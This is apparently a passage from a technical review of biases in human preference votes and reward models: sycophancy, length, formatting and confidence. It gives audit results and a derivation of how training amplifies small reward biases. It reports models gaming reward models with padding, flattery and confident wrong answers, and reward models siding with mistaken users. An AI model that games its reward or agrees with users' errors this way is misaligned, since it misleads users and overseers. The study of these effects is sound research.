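Sycophancy has been studied a lot, with less consistent results. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

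Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each, five crowd workers chose between a reply that corrected and explained the mistake and a reply that endorsed it. To make the endorsements convincing, the researchers had a reward model pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not check facts online or elsewhere, but the task was easier because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, whereas an Arena user might.

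Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, but simple measures of agreement ignore whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both how far an answer agreed with a user's claim and whether the claim was valid. In Arena votes, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate.

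The researchers' own figures also allow a less reassuring interpretation. In more than half of the Arena comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, voters in both Arena and HH-RLHF picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 60 Elo points. The largest gap the researchers list for Arena, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is hard to defend. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against agreement with such claims, so how people vote probably depends on who they are and what they are asked to do.

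People may also dislike disagreement without wanting more flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, with versions told to put accuracy first, be mildly sycophantic or be very sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the very sycophantic version 8.7%. In a separate test, 200 people discussed policy with one of the four versions, and 198 others got feedback on emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

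Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern for confidence, where voters penalised doubt but did not reward extra certainty. If voters mostly penalise answers that fall below a usual level, a single constant *b* describes their behaviour poorly, and a model gains little by exceeding that level.

A direct choice between assistants gave a different result. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Naveed and Fain's participants each saw only one version, which may have made differences harder to notice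 than in a side-by-side vote.

Voters can also like an answer that does harm they don't notice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, in which sycophantic replies about personal conflicts made people less willing to repair the relationship. A vote on the reply would capture little of this effect.

### Why voters rely on these cues

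Voters can see an answer's length, layout and tone at a glance, but checking its facts takes minutes, as the Berkeley students found when they reviewed Arena battles. Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, and their crowd workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds.

In a further study of 900 answers by Hosking and colleagues, raters agreed closely on whether an answer refused the request (an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but less on whether it contained factual errors (0.64). The researchers attribute the difference to the greater effort of checking facts. Refusals also lowered overall quality scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less.

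Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time, so inattention is not the main explanation. But the raters also judged the misplaced answers to be less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge specific errors.

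Relying on cues can also be sensible. In tests of nine models from 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that answers with expressions of certainty were correct 53% of the time, and answers with expressions of doubt 32%. Suppose a voter sees one answer of each kind and knows that exactly one is right. If the two are right or wrong independently at these rates, the confident one will be right about 71% of the time. (The real advantage is probably smaller, because models hedge more on hard questions, and both of a voter's answers respond to the same question.)

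Trusting a confident tone misleads people when the tone doesn't match accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an assistant. When the assistant sounded sure only if it was right, players made the correct decision about whether to rely on it 97% of the time. For another group, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and players accepted those answers 73% of the time. Even after the assistant's tone became reliable, this group made the correct decision in only 86% of rounds.

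### When raters share a mistake

Developers often have several people judge the same pair of answers and treat agreement as a sign of reliable data. This check can expose careless voters but not a bias that the voters share. Take two equally good answers, one of which has more of some superficial feature. Voters who ignore the feature choose at random, so any two of them agree half of the time. If the feature adds 2 to every voter's log-odds of choosing the answer with more of it, 88% of voters choose that answer and any two agree 79% of the time. A stronger shared bias therefore raises agreement and makes the data look more reliable.

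Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that paid raters are under strain, which could be one source of such a bias. A few vendors and platforms organise much of this work, so many raters have the same policies, software and schedules, and may see similar distressing material. Suppose raters under strain cast 20% of the votes, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting answer. The overall vote then shifts 3 points toward comforting answers, and checks based on agreement between raters will not remove the shift.

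Correlated errors also make the data less precise. If *n* raters work in a group and their judgments have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent judgments falls by a factor of

$$1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9. A thousand raters who cast one vote each then provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, and error bars that ignore the correlation are too narrow by a factor of about 4.6. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. Arena's visitors don't share an employer, so this mechanism applies mainly to the paid labelling that trains reward models.

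### How much voters differ

Averages can also hide disagreement among voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used a public set of Arena votes from 2023 to rank models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted in at least 25 battles. They correlated each user's ranking with the overall one, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo ratings from the same votes, the average was 0.43.

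The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, but their data probably exaggerate the problem. A typical user in the sample voted in about 60 battles involving up to 20 models, so each model appeared about six times. With six votes, a model's score has a standard error of roughly 140 Elo points, even if the opponents' scores are known exactly. Two users with identical tastes could therefore get very different rankings. A model that wins or loses all six battles has no finite Bradley-Terry score, whereas Elo ratings start from a common value and move gradually. The wide gap between the two methods' results suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise.

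Movva and colleagues found more reliable evidence of individual differences in Community Alignment, where many annotators judged enough conversations for comparison. They modelled each annotator's response to a feature as a draw from a common distribution, which separates real variation from sampling error. Annotators differed most in their preference between paragraphs and bulleted lists. They preferred lists overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

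Preferences also differ between groups of voters. An informal tone helped an answer on Arena but hurt it in PRISM, and flippant jokes helped on Arena and Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF. The groups differed most on harmful requests. HH-RLHF's crowd workers preferred replies that declined them, whereas refusing was associated with a 31-point lower win rate on Arena, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In these cases, they found that the losing answers had often correctly refused a toxic request while the winners complied. When they reversed such votes and recomputed the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

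## What reward models learn from human votes

Voters favour well-formatted answers, often favour longer ones and tend to dislike expressions of doubt. A reward model trained on their votes may copy these preferences. It may also learn a shortcut that the voters never used. For example, because long answers tend to be informative, it may reward length itself, even when the extra text is padding. Human evaluators are unlikely to object to a copied preference, because they share it, but they may well notice a shortcut.

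### How an audit works

Finding that a reward model gives long answers high scores does not show that it rewards length, because long answers also differ from short ones in content. Researchers therefore build counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer, rewritten to differ mainly in a single feature. The audit in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* has five steps:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to strengthen one feature, for instance to make it longer while changing nothing else.
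3. GPT-4o rewrites the new version to take the feature out again.
4. The reward model scores the versions from steps 2 and 3. The original answer plays no further part.
5. Three people compare the same two versions, and the researchers check whether the reward model's choice matches the majority's.

Step 3 is needed because rewriting has side effects. A language model that lengthens an answer may also fix a clumsy sentence or change the tone. If the researchers compared the longer version with the original, any reward for these other changes would look like a reward for length. With step 3, both versions have been through the rewriter, so most side effects should cancel out. The correction is imperfect because one version has had an extra rewrite, and because adding jargon can change what a sentence claims.

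The audit reports how often the reward model chooses the version with more of the feature, and how often its choice conflicts with the human majority. Both figures are hard to interpret because a reward model always picks the answer with the higher score, however small the lead. If adding a list raises an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.2, about 55% of voters and 57% of three-person majorities would choose the version with the list. A reward model would choose that version every time, and so conflict with 43% of the majorities, even though it had learned this effect exactly. The evidence of an error is stronger when the reward model tends to favor a feature that people tend to disfavor, or the reverse.

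### Comparing reward models with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers five features: structure (mostly lists), length, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means making many general statements instead of a few specific ones. The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference dataset from the company Skywork. They also tested three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

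People judged 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for structure, length and jargon came from Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The questions for vagueness were about language processing research and required expertise, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged the rest.

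Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time, with large differences between features:

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it | Conflict with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
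| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |

The researchers also correlated the change in each feature with the choices made by reward models and people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models, which tended to favour the altered versions, and −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavoured them.

The human majority is more reliable for some features than for others. The researchers measured agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Raters choosing at random between the two versions would average 75%, though the option to declare a tie lowers the level expected by chance. The raters reached 86% on vagueness, 81% on structure and 77% on jargon, but only 74% on sycophancy and 72% on length. A different set of raters might have reversed many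 of the majorities on sycophancy and length, so a conflict on a single pair means little for those features. The overall difference on length is more reliable, because people chose the longer version in only about a third of the pairs. Raters agreed most on vagueness, but those raters were researchers who knew what they were testing.

### Copied tastes and learned shortcuts

Some of these preferences are visible in the training data. The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection. Structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 111 Elo points. Answers with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time, a lead of about 31 points. The collection combines several datasets, and some of its labels came from models instead of people, so these figures only partly reflect human preferences.

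The training data, the reward models and the audit's participants all favored structured answers, so the reward models seem to have learned a preference that people share. Jargon, by contrast, won slightly more often than it lost in the training data, but when the researchers added it to an answer without adding substance, people rejected it about four times out of five. Technical terms in ordinary answers often come with technical knowledge, and the reward models may have learned to treat the terms as a sign of that knowledge.

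Length probably works in a similar way. Arena's voters favour longer answers on average, yet the audit's participants usually chose the shorter version. Naturally longer answers often contain more information, whereas GPT-4o had lengthened the audit's answers under instructions to change nothing else. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content, and that the reward stops rising with length beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Removing the entire effect of length on reward would therefore remove some useful signal along with the bias.

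These differences determine which biases an evaluation can reveal. If training leads a model to use more lists, both its reward and its win rate with human voters will rise, because voters favor lists about as much as the reward model does. Whether this shared bias is an error depends on whether the lists help readers, which can't be determined from the votes. The low conflict rate also doesn't show that models and people agree on when a list is useful. If each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, independently of the other, they would still conflict in only 19% of cases.

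Human evaluation has a better chance of catching a model that learns to write vague, padded or jargon-heavy answers, because people tend to prefer answers without these features. In the earlier worked example, this is the case where *b* is positive in the reward and negative among the evaluators. The audit isolated each feature and required participants to justify every choice in writing. Arena visitors may miss these problems because they don't have to give reasons and usually compare answers that differ in many ways at once.

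LLM judges offer less protection than human evaluators. In the same audit, they differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A policy that became vaguer could therefore score higher with both its reward model and an LLM judge while human readers liked it less. Whether the evaluation shares the reward model's bias depends on who evaluates, so a developer who replaces human voters with an LLM judge may lose the only check that would have caught the bias.

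### Bold type, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked at formatting in more detail. They collected answers to Arena prompts from seven language models, selected those with a given pattern and removed it. This produced 200 pairs per pattern, in which the two versions were otherwise identical. An unbiased model would choose the version with the pattern about half of the time. The table shows how often five of the seven models they tested did so, with ties counted as half:

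| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge that writes out its verdict) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model that combines several criteria) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr (DPO model used as a reward model) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

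Most of the models strongly favoured bold type. Their preferences for the other patterns varied widely, so "format bias" is not something a reward model simply has or lacks. FsfairX chose the answer with emojis only 15% of the time, which is as far from neutral as 85%, yet Zhang and colleagues describe it as biased on every pattern except emojis and exclamation marks. An aversion also distorts training, in the opposite direction. The results for links are harder to interpret, because removing a link can remove useful information.

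In a set of human votes from Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 is the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Human voters might therefore notice if training filled a model's answers with emojis, but they would probably approve of extra bold type.

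Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues started with a preference dataset from which they had removed every answer containing bold type or lists, then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. They trained a new reward model on each mixture:

| Share of biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
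| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% share is roughly 500 pairs. They probably had such a large effect because they all favored lists and the rest of the dataset contained no lists to contradict them. In ordinary votes a list sometimes loses, which should weaken the bias, so the experiment exaggerates how easily natural data would create an effect of this size. But it also shows that deleting formatted answers from the training data is a poor safeguard, since a few hundred consistent examples from another source can create the bias. Even the reward model trained with no biased pairs slightly favored bold type.

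### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence by varying the stated confidence of otherwise identical answers. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, and added a line to each stating a confidence from 0 to 10. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, and the prompt explained the scale.

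An ordinary reward model and a model trained with DPO both consistently favoured the copy of an answer with a high score over the copy with a low score, whether the answer had been the better or the worse of its original pair. They also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high score and the better answer had a low one than when neither had a score.

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the models can hardly have learned this preference from votes on such scores. They more likely generalised from ordinary votes on answers with confident or hesitant wording. That signal can be weak, as in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, but even a weak preference determines which of two otherwise identical answers scores higher.

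More recent reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another*, an audit from March 2026, tested five reward models. Three came from Skywork's second generation, including the one then at the top of the leading benchmark, and one came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older and much weaker model based on DeBERTa, included for comparison. The researchers used questions about common sense, mathematics and general knowledge, and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

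A good reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer last. All five models reversed the last two, rewarding unhedged wrong answers more than hedged ones. Their accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged.

The researchers also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the most reward. Ideally, a reward model would give the most reward to high confidence on questions where it can identify the right answer, and to lower confidence elsewhere. The correlation between the highest-scoring label and the model's accuracy was 0.35 for the best model, 0.18 and 0.07 for two others from the same series, and zero for the oldest.

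Neither audit had people judge the same pairs, so it is unclear how much of this bias human evaluators share. Voters penalise hedging in several datasets and overlook errors in assertive answers, which suggests they share much of it.

### Agreement with the user

To test sycophancy, *One Bias After Another* added a suggested answer to the user's question. It kept only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct option highest without a suggestion. If the model then switched to match a wrong suggestion, it could not have been deferring to a user who might know better.

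| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama, 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama, 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

(8B means 8 billion parameters.) Even the best model abandoned a correct answer in nearly a quarter of cases. The Allen Institute's model accepted almost every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones, so its high figure in the last column partly reflects a tendency to agree with any suggestion. DeBERTa agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often, even though it had identified the right answers beforehand, which looks more like instability than flattery.

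Shapira and colleagues found the same tendency in free-form answers. For each prompt that contained a misconception, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the average scores from public reward models. On a significant share of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher. The share was similar across several datasets and reward model designs.

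*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models chose sycophantic versions slightly less often than people did, but it tested a different kind of sycophancy from the other two studies. It made answers to questions of opinion more agreeable in tone, whereas the other two tested whether a reward model accepts a factual mistake. People don't always catch factual mistakes either, as Sharma and colleagues found with misconceptions that were hard to recognise.

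Reward models may also represent some of these biases in similar ways. According to work cited by Lamparth and colleagues, answers that exploit a reward model's sycophancy and answers that exploit its length bias occupy nearly the same region of its internal representations. A detector trained on one kind also identifies the other.

### When a correction goes too far

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now choose their training data to counteract it. *One Bias After Another* suggests that this can produce the opposite bias. For school mathematics problems, the researchers prepared a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong solution of about 184 words and a padded correct solution of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded. DeBERTa chose the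 correct solution more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring the shorter, wrong solution.

A newer reward model can penalise padding in mathematics and still give longer answers higher scores on average elsewhere, where the extra length may be useful. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of general tasks, the reward from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.27 with length, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A single measure of length bias would hide how the same model's treatment of length differs between tasks.

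The audit also found two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described. When the prompt listed several options, the scores depended partly on the position of the correct one, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. The scores also varied with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The researchers measured this resemblance by checking how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with nine others. On average, it explained only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it explained 4% to 16%.

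Reward models that look independent can share biases like these because many have a common origin. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on the original RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Checking one of these reward models against another would be a weak test for these biases.

### Pairs where voters chose the plainer answer

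The audits so far used rewritten answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) built a test from real Arena votes. From 140,000 votes, it kept only pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown formatting (such as headings, lists and bold type), but the voter chose the shorter answer. The resulting benchmark, Arena-StyleConflict, has 1,000 pairs, all in English, each with a single question and none involving programming.

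The five reward models that the researchers tested chose the same answer as the voter in 32.8% of the pairs on average. Their scores on two other tests for bias varied in a different way:

| Reward model | Arena-StyleConflict | RM-Bench, hard setting | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% | 50.9% | 70.1% |
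| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.9% | 70.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

When a score falls below the 50% expected from coin flips, much of the shortfall could come from how the researchers selected the pairs. Suppose people cast one vote on each of 200 pairs. In 140 of them, 70% of voters favour the longer answer, and in the other 60 only 35% do. An ideal predictor, which knows these odds, picks the longer answer in the first group and the shorter one in the second, and on average it matches 137 of the 200 votes, or 68.5%.

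The predictor correctly predicts 39 of the 81 votes for the shorter answer (48%) and 98 of the 119 votes for the longer answer (82%). It has not exaggerated the voters' taste, but keeping only the votes for the shorter answer removes most of the votes it predicts correctly. If every pair were like those in the large group, it would score zero on the votes that remain.

The results for Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. It scored 22.9% on Arena-StyleConflict, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that it matched 67.6% of the votes in PPE Preference. That larger set of human preferences, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), was not selected in this way. Measuring how far the reward models exaggerate would require their accuracy on the mirror-image pairs, where voters chose the longer answer, and an estimate of how predictable the votes are.

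Comparisons between reward models are more informative because all five were tested on the same pairs. RM-Mistral-7B chose the longer answer in about 80% of cases where the voter had rejected it, and InternLM2-7B did so in about half. But a high score still does not necessarily indicate good judgment. InternLM2-7B's 50.7% is about what random choice would produce, and the model came last on JudgeBiasBench, which tests seven superficial biases with rewritten answers.

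### How current reward models score

Two widely used benchmarks avoid this problem by deciding which answer is right without a vote. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, in most cases from the same language model so that a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger model. People, unit tests or answer keys confirmed which was right. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer differs only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

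Every answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the hard ones. Because the easy and hard comparisons use the same underlying answers, the gap between the two scores shows how much style affects the reward.

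| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42 points |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 36 points |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 22 points |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 11 points |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B, larger dataset (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4 points |

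The 2024 model had the highest average of the nearly 40 that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested, but it still did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. A year later, the best models had nearly closed the gap between easy and hard comparisons. Better training data probably explains much of the improvement. Skywork's second generation learned from 26 million pairs, selected with help from people who had to check facts with a search engine. By contrast, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on Skywork's older data, and the model scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons and 42.4% on the hard ones. The base model matters too, since two reward models of the same size and series, built on different bases, have gaps of 22 and 11 points.

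A high score on RM-Bench is good evidence that a reward model can detect checkable errors despite differences in length and Markdown, but it is weaker evidence about other biases. The Llama model that scored 86.5% on the hard comparisons also favored 30.8% of wrong suggestions in *One Bias After Another* and gave more reward to wrong answers stated without doubt.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of skills but does not vary style systematically. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts are real user questions that earlier benchmarks had not included. In the first five areas, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

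The ties area is the most relevant to superficial preferences. It has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct colours. This measures how large an arbitrary preference is compared with the reward for being right, which a simple count of wins does not.

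When Malik and colleagues published their results, Skywork's second-generation 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest average score, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic, 96.7% on safety, 84.6% on factual accuracy, 81.2% on ties, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, averaged 79.5%.

In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replace the single scoring network with a language model that consults rubrics, reference answers and tools such as a code checker before it decides. They report that it consistently outperforms conventional LLM judges on reward benchmarks.

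## How training enlarges a small bias in the reward

A reward model with a slight preference for long answers can make a trained model's answers much longer. Training shifts probability towards answers that score well, so a preference that would sway only a few votes in a hundred can change most of the answers. How far a feature moves depends on the strength of the preference, how much the starting model's answers vary, how the feature relates to quality, and how tightly the KL penalty holds the model to its starting point.

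### From the reward to the trained model

Recall that the best policy under the penalised objective reweights the starting model's answers by their reward:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here *Z* is the rescaling factor. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*. Multiplying this bell curve by e^(r/β) moves it to the right and leaves its shape alone, because the exponents combine:

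$$-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2v} + \frac{r}{\beta} = -\frac{(r-m-v/\beta)^2}{2v} + \text{constant}$$

The average reward therefore rises by *v*/β.

Any other feature of the answers, *g*, moves only to the extent that it varies together with the reward. The covariance of two quantities measures this: it is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If *g* and *r* are jointly normal, *g* equals a straight-line function of *r* with slope Cov(*g*, *r*)/*v*, plus a remainder independent of *r*. The reweighting depends on an answer only through its reward, so the average of the remainder stays the same. The average of *g* then changes by the slope times the rise in reward:

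$$\Delta g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)}{v} \cdot \frac{v}{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)}{\beta}$$

Lamparth and colleagues use the same result to build theoretical examples in which correcting a reward goes wrong. The covariance is calculated over the starting model's own answers, so the same reward model can affect different starting models differently.

Now apply this to the earlier worked example, where the reward is *q* + 0.5*f*. Let quality have a variance of 0.11 and the feature a variance of 1, and set β to 0.2. The result depends heavily on whether better answers tend to have more or less of the feature:

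| | Quality and feature unrelated | Quality and feature in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of quality and feature | 0 | −0.3 |
| Covariance of quality and reward | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Covariance of feature and reward | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Change in quality | +0.55 | −0.2 |
| Change in feature | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Change in measured score | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Measured change in Elo points | +313 | +52 |
| Elo points due to quality | +96 | −35 |

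For instance, the covariance of quality and reward in the last column is 0.11 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.04, and dividing by 0.2 gives the fall of 0.2. These changes were taken as given in the worked example.

When quality and the feature are unrelated, the model improves, but voters with the same bias as the reward would credit it with more than three times the true improvement. Quality accounts for 31% of the gain in score because it accounts for 31% of the reward's variance. The feature's contribution grows with the square of *b* because a larger *b* increases both how far the feature moves and how much each unit of movement adds to the score. With *b* at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the feature would still rise by half a standard deviation but would add only 0.05 to the score.

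Quality falls only if it conflicts strongly with the feature. In this example the correlation between them must be below −0.66, and in the last column it is −0.90. If the standard deviation of quality were above 0.5, no correlation could make quality fall. Long answers are often more thorough, so such a conflict is unlikely across ordinary prompts, and inflated gains are more likely than a decline. Prompts in which the user states a false belief are an exception, because an answer that agrees with that belief is wrong.

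Changing β scales all these shifts by the same factor. Setting it to 0.4 would halve them, so a stronger penalty reduces real improvement along with the inflation. Best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a similar effect without any training. With 16 draws and no relation between quality and the feature, the kept answer is better by 0.32 on average and has 1.5 standard deviations more of the feature. Quality again accounts for 31% of the gain in reward.

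The formula above is most reliable for small shifts in the policy. It assumes that answers are normally distributed, which real answers are not, and a reward model may become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the text it was trained on. In the formula, quality also changes at a constant rate as 1/β grows, so it cannot rise and then fall, as the accuracy of Kenton and colleagues' mathematics model did.

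Training can also change a feature that has no effect on the reward, if it correlates with one that raises the reward. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A reward that increased with length but didn't depend on agreement might therefore make a model slightly less likely to side with the user. Such correlations can also undermine attempts to correct a bias. When the researchers penalised length during training, the answers became shorter but the model became overconfident.

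### Length as the early example

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, measured something close to the covariance in the formula. They used an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF to score 4,000 answers from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Reward rose strongly with length. In one of their examples, a user asks for a sentence that applies the saying "a stitch in time saves nine". The starting model writes one sentence about a brother who never puts off repairs, while the model trained on the reward writes two sentences about a car. The longer answer isn't bad enough for anyone to reject it on sight.

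In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained reward models on three public preference datasets and found that longer answers accounted for a large part of the reward gained in training. When they replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length, training still produced most of the improvement over the starting model, as judged by other language models. The judges evidently favoured length too, since the length-only reward contained no information about content. Wen and colleagues cite a case from the same work in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes wrote long answers of lower quality.

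Newer reward models depend less on length. In the *One Bias After Another* audit, the correlation between reward and length was less than half as high for a 2025 Skywork model as for the much older DeBERTa. The formula says that a feature moves by its correlation with the reward times the reward's standard deviation, divided by β. If both models' scores had the same standard deviation and β were the same, length would move less than half as far with the newer model. This estimate is rough because the audit compared answers to many different prompts. The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, since training can change the answers but not the prompts users send.

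### Agreement with a mistaken user

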